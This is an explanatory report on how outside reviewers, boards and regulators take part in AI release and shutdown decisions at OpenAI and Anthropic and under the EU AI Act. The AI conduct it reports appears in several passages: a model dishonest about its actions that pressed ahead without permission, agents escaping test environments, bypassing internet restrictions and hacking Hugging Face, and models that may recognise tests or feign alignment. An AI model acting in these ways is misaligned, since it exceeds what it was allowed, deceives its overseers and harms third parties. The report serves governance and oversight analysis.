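# Independent review of high-stakes AI deployment and shutdown decisions

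## What is a review body that recommends while someone else decides?

A review body is a person or organization that investigates a high-stakes decision and recommends what to do, while someone else keeps the power to decide. Air accident investigators, for example, find out why an aircraft crashed and recommend changes, and a regulator or an airline decides whether to make them. Some AI developers now bring in outsiders on similar terms when they choose whether to deploy a powerful model, keep it running, shut it down or restart it.

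In November 2026, for example, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic had given METR access to internal data and let it interview staff, and METR concluded that the company was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR could publish that conclusion, but it could not make Anthropic slow down.

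### The three roles

The developer builds the system and holds most of the evidence about it, such as training records, test results and logs of how its own staff use the model. The review body investigates and recommends. The decision-maker, who may be an executive, a board or a public authority, has the formal power to release, restrict, stop or restart the system.

At the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, the developer and the decision-maker are usually the same firm. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, staff experts assess the risks and write a report, which colleagues then criticize. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company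 will deploy or develop. An outside reviewer that can only recommend has to persuade people who know the system better than it does and who also answer for the company's revenue. If it can't persuade them, it has to tell the public.

Giving the decision to a board takes it away from the managers who built the model, but the board still depends on those managers for information. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out that many company directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them. At Anthropic, the board normally learns of the decision after the executives have made it. But if the decision rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already create, the board must explicitly approve the report. So must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees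 that helps choose the board.

A public authority making the decision neither built the system nor earns money from it. It needs someone to tell it the facts, so the review body's main task becomes informing the authority rather than challenging it.

Automated decision systems in public services spread these roles across more organizations. Suppose a police department buys software that predicts where crimes will occur. The vendor is the developer and knows how the software computes its predictions. The department is the decision-maker, and only its records show what officers did with the predictions. A reviewer needs information from both, but the vendor may have no obligation to provide it. Axon, a vendor that sells tasers to police, set up an ethics board to advise it on its products, while each police department still decided how to use them.

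### To see, to publish, to delay, to forbid

The word "oversight" covers four powers that a reviewer can hold separately. The power to see gives the reviewer access to evidence, including conversations with staff. The power to publish lets the reviewer tell outsiders what it found, even when the developer dislikes it. The power to delay means the decision must wait until the review is over. The power to forbid lets the reviewer block a decision the executive has approved.

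An auditor checks conduct against a set of rules. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The review covers only procedure, so the auditor can confirm that every step took place without judging whether the model is dangerous.

A model evaluator tests the system itself. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how the evaluation company sent six people to work inside OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for four months. They are embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access to some of a developer's internal systems and staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces the terms. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Those terms give Apollo much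 of the power to see internal information and publish findings, but it has no power to delay a release.

A review can be thorough and still come too late. Under its policy, Anthropic sends a risk report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board, and asks for comments within 30 days. But executives approve the report before the board receives it, so the outside comments will usually arrive weeks after the decision. In future, Anthropic hopes to finish outside reviews before the board's own review. For now, it requires a full outside review only when the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one.

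Ethics boards vary most, and can be internal or external. Schuett and colleagues write that internal boards get information more easily but cannot enforce anything, while a contract can make an external board's decisions binding. Even then, a company that ignores the board risks at worst a claim for breach of contract. When they wrote, the only ethics board they knew of with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram. An advisory board can still apply pressure, for example by publishing its view or resigning. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

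Regulators typically have the power to forbid. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that at the end of November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would give regulators this power over frontier models. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models and report the results, but regulators would decide whether to block a commercial release, or even training or use inside the company.

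| Body | See | Publish | Delay | Forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor (Anthropic's yearly procedural review) | Whether the company followed its own procedures | No public report promised | No | No |
| Model evaluator (Apollo Research at OpenAI) | Selected models, data and staff | Yes, with redactions | No | No |
| Ethics board | More if internal, less if external | Depends on its charter | Depends on its charter | Rarely, and only by contract |
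| Regulator (in Amodei's proposal) | Results of mandatory tests | Not specified | Yes, by blocking | Yes |

A review body that can forbid an action makes part of the decision itself, and this is also true inside a company. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 would let each of several senior managers veto a training run. Those managers review the evidence, but each is also a decision-maker.

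### Release, continued use, stopping and restarting

A release decision puts a system into use, often first inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. A developer that offers a model through its own servers can undo the release by switching off access, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it cannot call back the copies.

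Release decisions also allow the most time for review, because the developer chooses the date. Waiting costs the developer money and weakens its competitive position. Mathur reports that Amodei called a six-week postponement of Anthropic's next training run substantial, in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. A mistaken delay mostly hurts the developer and its customers, but a mistaken release can hurt people who never dealt with either. This is probably the best argument for letting someone other than the developer examine the evidence.

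A system can keep running without anyone deciding that it should, so continued use has no natural deadline. A review schedule sets one. Anthropic's policy, for instance, requires a report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models. The lack of a deadline matters a great deal in public services. If a policing system makes errors, each one may seem minor, but it affects a person who did not choose the system and may not know it exists. Removing the system burdens the department, and the public too if the predictions were any good.

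A decision to stop a system allows the least time for review, since the system keeps running while reviewers read. IT之家 reports that one of OpenAI's guidelines would automatically pause a training run if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time. No reviewer takes part at that moment, and it is hard to see how one could. An unnecessary pause in training delays the developer, but abruptly switching off software that an emergency service relies on could injure someone the same day. A decision to restart, like a decision to release, leaves more time for review, but the decision-maker has just learned that its earlier confidence was misplaced.

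*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of two decisions OpenAI made within days of each other in September 2026. The company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not always honest about its actions and pressed ahead on tasks without permission. It also paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI told the newspaper that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the paused models.

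METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight for halting development, and six for both. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere has neither. The count includes an older Anthropic policy. In the current one, Anthropic's firm commitments to delay depend on what its competitors are doing, though it says it may pause in other circumstances too.

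### Safety cases and risk reports

Much of a reviewer's work starts from a safety case, the developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers also use safety cases in the car industry, healthcare and high-rise construction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes its definition from that tradition, which ties each case to one application in one operating environment. A case for a chatbot with no internet access therefore does not carry over to the same model working with a company's passwords. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that the system poses no unacceptable risk. A reviewer can help estimate the risk, but someone with authority has to decide what level is acceptable.

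OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

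A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. In it, the developer can conclude that the risk is significant and that it will go ahead anyway, which a safety case does not allow. Anthropic has committed to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and to explain whether it thinks the benefits justify those risks.

A reviewer of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has to work through eight numbered claims about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. The third is that severe misalignment which is unknown to Anthropic and present across a model's behavior is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, but each on its own reaches only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent of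 one another, but to much less if they share a weakness. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A reviewer who wanted to challenge the third claim would probably start with that limitation.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this kind of reading a "holistic review". Reviewers trace each step from evidence to conclusion and look for familiar errors, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Forum concedes that documents describe the intended design, which may differ from what happens in operation, and that a reader who runs no tests will miss some ways around the safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI values Anthropic's reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

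### Why divide the work, and where it goes wrong

A company may need outside reviewers because its own staff, though they know their model best, may lack the knowledge to judge whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Some of that knowledge is classified. Commercial pressure can also tempt a company to cut corners on safety, as Schuett and colleagues note, and outside reviewers help with this only if they are free of that pressure themselves. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, asks that AI companies neither own nor govern their evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.

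The division also keeps responsibility for the final choice with the decision-maker. An executive who releases a model against advice cannot claim that the reviewer made the decision. The arrangement works only if the company keeps doing its own checks, and Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less carefully once they know an ethics board will also review them.

A reviewer may give bad advice because it does not know enough or because it does not say what it knows. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access" in September 2026. When the program began in November, critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that assessors could not read the company's internal messages and that at least one group could talk freely only with pre-approved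 staff. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Candor is harder for outsiders to check, because a reviewer that needs the developer's permission to come back next year has a reason to soften its report, and the public would not see what any softening removed.

The decision-maker may also hear good advice and ignore it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. One remedy is a "comply or explain" rule, which leaves the decision with the decision-maker but requires it to follow a recommendation or publish its reasons for not following it. Anthropic has accepted a roughly similar duty for its own statements. When it describes a safeguard in a risk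 report, it must keep to that description or report the change. It also asks outside reviewers for recommendations and lets them publish, but its rules for external review do not require it to reply.

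## Who reviews and who decides at AI companies?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, employees prepare the evidence about a new model and executives decide whether to release it. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can halt a release, a power OpenAI confirmed in an agreement with the state of California. Anthropic relies more on outside reviewers, who can publish their views but cannot delay a release.

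### A release at OpenAI

If OpenAI trains a model that might be good enough at hacking to cause serious damage, employees test it and pass the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own safety leaders. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, the group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are strong enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board may reverse that decision.

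OpenAI's board oversees releases through its Safety and Security Committee. According to *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024), the committee at first only made recommendations to the full board. After a 90-day review of the company's safety processes, it recommended, among other things, that it become an independent oversight committee, and OpenAI agreed. Company leaders now brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, so it still learns about a model from the people who want to release it. Together with the full board, it can delay a release until the company addresses the committee's concerns.

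Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report by advocacy groups on OpenAI's restructuring, quotes his testimony in federal court in May 2026. Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He also said that nobody at the company had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power. But Kolter was describing his own committee's record, and OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed, for how long, or what changed as a result.

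### The commitments to California and Delaware

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a business with a public mission in its charter, which the nonprofit still controls. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state and could have objected. He agreed not to after OpenAI made a series of commitments, which the two sides set out in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Attorney General's Office. Several of them concern the committee:

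- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
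- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board. He can observe all meetings of the corporation's board and its committees, and he receives the same regular information as its directors, plus anything else they receive about AI safety.
- Within a year, a second director would also sit only on the nonprofit's board.

Delaware's attorney general issued a separate statement of no objection, which contains the same commitments, according to Not For Private Gain.

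The committee's power to halt a release that the thresholds would allow matters because OpenAI writes the thresholds. Without this power, the committee could check only whether OpenAI had followed its own rules. The chair's right to information is weaker than it looks because he sees only what the corporation's directors see. If managers keep a problem from the directors, he won't hear about it either.

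The scope of the approval right is also unclear. The memorandum mentions halting a release, but a model can do harm during testing, before anyone proposes to release it. The committee's broader authority covers safety processes for both "model development and deployment", so it may be able to stop a test or a training run too. That depends on the contract between the nonprofit and the corporation. OpenAI had to give Bonta a copy but has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security matter.

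These commitments are harder to abandon than a voluntary policy. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. Senior staff of the corporation must be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter. However, OpenAI can make important changes to the committee's authority without Bonta's consent, as long as it notifies him in advance.

### What critics say about compliance

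In September 2026, Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI on 20 commitments. It rated five as kept, including the committee's power to halt releases, a rating based on Kolter's testimony. It presumed that OpenAI was keeping eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially broken and the other four as partly met or undecided.

The critics' main worry was the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into the platform. On June 27 OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. The critics could not establish whether anyone had told the committee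 about these warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation into the attack.

For this reason, the critics judged that directors may have broken their duty to consider only the mission. The attack is weak evidence for that charge, because it shows that OpenAI's testing was unsafe but not that any director put profit first. The attack also raises a more serious doubt about whether the committee heard about the June and July warnings. If it did not, its power to intervene could not have helped.

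Staffing makes this more likely. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the critics found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation, although it has hired people to make grants. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit can ask the corporation for staff and resources, which the corporation must lend for free. If the two disagree about how much the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

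When the critics wrote, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, so the committee's other members were overseeing a company they also helped run. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is a notable OpenAI customer. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, and by September it had not done so.

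The critics also object to a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and a European code of practice. Breaking this policy can bring penalties under SB 53. According to Not For Private Gain, it is narrower than the Preparedness Framework, applies mostly to models OpenAI releases outside the company, and leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. If that is right, OpenAI could bypass the group without breaking the policy that carries penalties.

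Others have criticized particular decisions or the agreement as a whole. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, a coalition asked Bonta to examine whether the nonprofit was following the memorandum and whether its oversight was independent enough.

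### California's lawsuit

Bonta had presented the agreement as a safety measure, saying in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritize safety. In August 2026 he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and in late September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

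Bonta's suit is based on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on the commitments about the committee. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites those two laws but not the charity law behind the memorandum, and the opening paragraphs mention neither the memorandum nor the committee. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) explains that the unfair competition law prohibits illegal and fraudulent business practices, so Bonta could still use a broken commitment as evidence.

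The memorandum left him free to sue on other grounds, because both sides reserved their rights in any other litigation. One likely reason he chose a nuisance claim is that it lets him challenge how OpenAI tests its models. The memorandum gives the committee power over safety decisions but sets no standard for that testing. He is also suing the nonprofit, whose committee is responsible for supervising the corporation's safety work.

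Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he is suing over, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is also asking for monitoring systems, secure test environments and penalties of $2,500 per violation, Engadget reports. If he wins, a court will decide which safeguards OpenAI needs during testing, a decision the company and its board have made until now.

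In the complaint, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had dealt constructively with Bonta's office. No court has tested these claims yet. If Bonta is right, even a public official with subpoena power had trouble finding out what happened inside the company.

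### A release at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes its risk reports on a schedule, so it can release a new model between reports. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves such a release on the basis of the company's own risk assessment. If the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analyzed in public, the company must publish an analysis of the new model at release. No outsider has to review that analysis, because the rules on external review apply only to risk reports.

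The same can happen with models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic must explain in its next risk report how it decided to deploy such a model and whether the decision still looks reasonable. By then, staff may have been using the model for months.

An external review becomes mandatory when two conditions are both met, and different people judge each one. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that the public version of a risk report leaves out too much. The company determines whether a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

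A model can cross the threshold in two ways. Anthropic's models might be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. Or AI might speed up AI research so much that the field makes two years' normal progress in one, with further acceleration likely to follow. Anthropic defines normal progress as the rate it would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. METR found in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but this does not settle whether the threshold has been crossed, because it compares progress with the previous year's rate instead of that baseline.

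In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress stayed steady or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. That definition may be sensible, but the threshold also determines when outsiders must review the company's reasoning, and their review could be useful well before progress accelerates.

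Since version 3.2 of its policy took effect in April 2026, Anthropic has had to arrange an external review of all or part of a risk report whenever the Trust asks. The same update gave the Trust regular briefings and the power to approve reviewers. Anthropic still proposes the reviewers, after consulting its board. The Trust can reject a candidate, but the policy does not let it appoint someone else. A review that the Trust requests may stay private.

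Anthropic requires reviewers to have experience testing for dangerous abilities and to know how such tests can mislead. For example, a model might pretend to share its developer's aims during training. The reviewing organization, the people doing the review, and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors must also have no close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic looks for reviewers with reasons to be candid and rules out, for instance, teams whose income and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

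Anthropic gives reviewers a nearly complete version of the report. It may remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, and it expects to spend some time answering reviewers' questions. The policy does not guarantee access to the models or the underlying records, which an embedded assessor might have. Since July, Anthropic has also been allowed to give different sections to different reviewers, as long as at least one reviewer sees each section. This makes it easier to match reviewers to subjects, but it may mean that nobody outside the company sees the whole argument. For instance, a claim that a model is unlikely to sabotage research may depend on evidence about monitoring in another section.

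Anthropic asks reviewers to say whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, which main claims they dispute and how the company could reduce the risks. It also asks them to judge the redactions. Reviewers can tell the public that redacted material matters to their disagreement with the company without revealing it, so readers at least know that the public version is not enough to settle the dispute.

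This review process does not bind Anthropic, which calls it an experiment and says it wants the reviewers' judgments to "carry significant weight" with the public and its employees. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide. If their case relies on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must also approve. Otherwise, the policy does not give the Trust a power like that of OpenAI's committee to halt a release.

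Employees provide another check at Anthropic. At least 200 of them receive the complete risk report, and they can object if the public version leaves out too much. Until July, everyone with ordinary clearance received the complete report. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. They can report a breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also interprets the policy and approves deployments, or to another executive. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member.

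Anthropic can change all these rules itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The safety frameworks that three other developers published in 2025 describe review in less detail. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 required internal governance bodies to approve the company's response when a model neared a danger threshold, and named two councils at Google DeepMind and one at Google as examples. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of the same month, research and product teams reviewed the remaining risks, with specialists from other fields as needed, and a leadership team then approved the model or asked for more work. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 planned to make named employees responsible for particular risks, but did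 not set up a separate body to review releases. None of the three frameworks gave an outside reviewer the power to hold back a release.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord on advanced AI with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it.

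The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that nobody can enforce it in court, so it gives neither the auditor nor the overseer legal power to stop a release. A company could give its board committee that power, as OpenAI already has, or limit the committee to advising. An auditor who finds that the controls work may not have assessed whether a particular model is safe to release.

The table compares the companies' own arrangements. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe their 2025 frameworks.

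| Company | Reviewer | Decision-maker | Reviewer's powers | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Recommend | None described |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Chief executive or delegate, subject to the committee | Require safeguards or halt a release | None for the committee; the corporation owes a yearly public report on its mission |
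| Anthropic | External reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Comment and recommend | Anthropic asks for a public report, but a review for the Trust may be private |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same two executives; the board and the Trust must also approve some reports | Request a review, approve reviewers, approve some reports | None described |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Internal councils | Approve the response to a danger threshold | None described |
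| Meta | Research and product teams, with other specialists | Leadership team | Advise | None described |
| xAI | No separate body described | Not specified | None described | None described |

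## What do governments and laws provide for?

Some laws create reviewers of AI systems and others require developers to use reviewers, but few specify what happens after a bad review. The European Union has the most complete procedure. A panel of independent experts can warn about a dangerous model, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can then test the model and call for its withdrawal. The Commission may also decide to do nothing. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models but cannot block them. The new American state laws mostly cover who may audit an AI system and how often.

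### How the EU procedure works

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It adds more duties when a model poses "systemic risk", roughly a danger of large-scale harm. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. Its power to do so began on August 2, 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

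The Act's review body is a scientific panel that investigates and advises the European Commission, which makes the decisions. The Commission has appointed 60 experts to the panel, most of them academics, for renewable two-year terms. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

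The procedure usually starts with a "qualified alert", the panel's formal warning to the AI Office. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, allows an alert when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. Members can draft an alert without a request from the AI Office, but a majority of the whole panel, 31 of its 60 members, must approve it. The Commission pays members for tasks that the AI Office requests, so anyone who drafts an unrequested alert may not be paid for it.

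Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert, and it can ask for more information before it decides. If it closes the alert, the rules do not require it to say why. It must give reasons when it refuses to seek information for the panel, or when it turns down a national authority that wants the panel's help. The EU therefore has no "comply or explain" duty for the decision to close an alert, where the panel would most need one.

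Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but is not required to. The Act's preamble seems to go further. Recital 163, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 163*, refers to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but a preamble cannot create a duty that the articles leave out. The panel's opinions and recommendations go on a public website unless they contain confidential material, which might put some pressure on the Commission. But the European Commission's rules do not list alerts among the documents it must publish, so a closed alert could stay private.

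To check a suspicion, the panel needs information that only the developer has, but it cannot demand it directly. The member leading the task needs the support of a third of the panel (20 members) and must show that the work cannot proceed without the information. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission can send the developer a request under Article 91. The developer must answer and can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Only the lead member and up to two contributors may read the answer, so the other 57 members could have to vote on an alert without seeing the evidence.

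Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may also evaluate the model itself, either to check compliance when written answers are not enough or to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert. It can start without an alert, but it must consult the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states. The Commission may bring in independent experts, including members of the panel.

These evaluators can get more access to a model than most outsiders. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July 2026, lets the Commission demand a model's weights, its source code, access to the servers it runs on, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot track what the evaluators do. An embedded assessor has to negotiate for such terms.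 However, these rules cover access to the model, so the Commission would probably have to use an information request to get internal messages.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission reviews any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the past 12 months, and the developer may object to the choice. These rules could leave fewer experts to choose from, because the organizations that know frontier models best often learned about them by working with the developers. METR, for example, has worked with Anthropic. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired METR, along with other specialists, to help it spot signs of models evading human oversight.

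### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

Once the Commission has the evidence, *Article 93* lets it ask a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but a request to withdraw or recall a model does not have to. The Commission could therefore ask for a withdrawal without evaluating the model first, as long as it considered the step "necessary and appropriate". This is odd, since a withdrawal usually costs a developer far more than an extra safeguard.

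Before making any of these requests, the AI Office may hold talks with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare the matter finished. A developer facing withdrawal of its model would have good reason to make such an offer. Once the AI Office decides to act on an alert, one member of the panel and two contributors advise the Commission on what to do.

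The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can enforce them by opening a case that may lead to a fine. The developer then gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the measures it requested don't work or if the developer breaks a binding commitment.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens such a case. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and it does not need an alert from the panel. This is the fastest legal route to a stop decision in the EU, but only the Commission can use it.

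### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Some went to developers of leading models and covered security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring after release. Mondaq reports that others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later told Portuguese journalists that every company had answered the safety questions. On November 6 the AI Office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were responsible, and what the companies had changed.

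The panel helped to write these questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel held a special meeting on the escapes on October 9 and met again on November 23. That account mentions no qualified alert, and there is no public sign that the Commission has asked any developer to withdraw a model. So far the panel has influenced the Commission through ordinary advice, and the steps from alert to withdrawal remain untested.

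The Commission has also had trouble learning about incidents. Developers must report serious ones to the AI Office, and Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent reports. But she admitted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site that hosts software packages. A panel that relies on the AI Office for information won't learn about incidents the office doesn't know of.

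The European Commission is trying to rely less on what developers tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models.

### Can the EU stop a model during testing?

The escapes raised a legal question that is important for the timing of review: whether the EU's rules apply while a model is still being tested. The Commission told Soares's outlet, Tech Policy Press, that developers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply from the start of a large training run until the model's retirement. Yet a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

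These two statements are hard to reconcile. If the official is right, the Commission can step in only after a test has gone wrong. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around when a company places something on the market. A power to withdraw a model from the market is not much use when the model never reached it, as in the kind of incident that prompted the Commission's questions.

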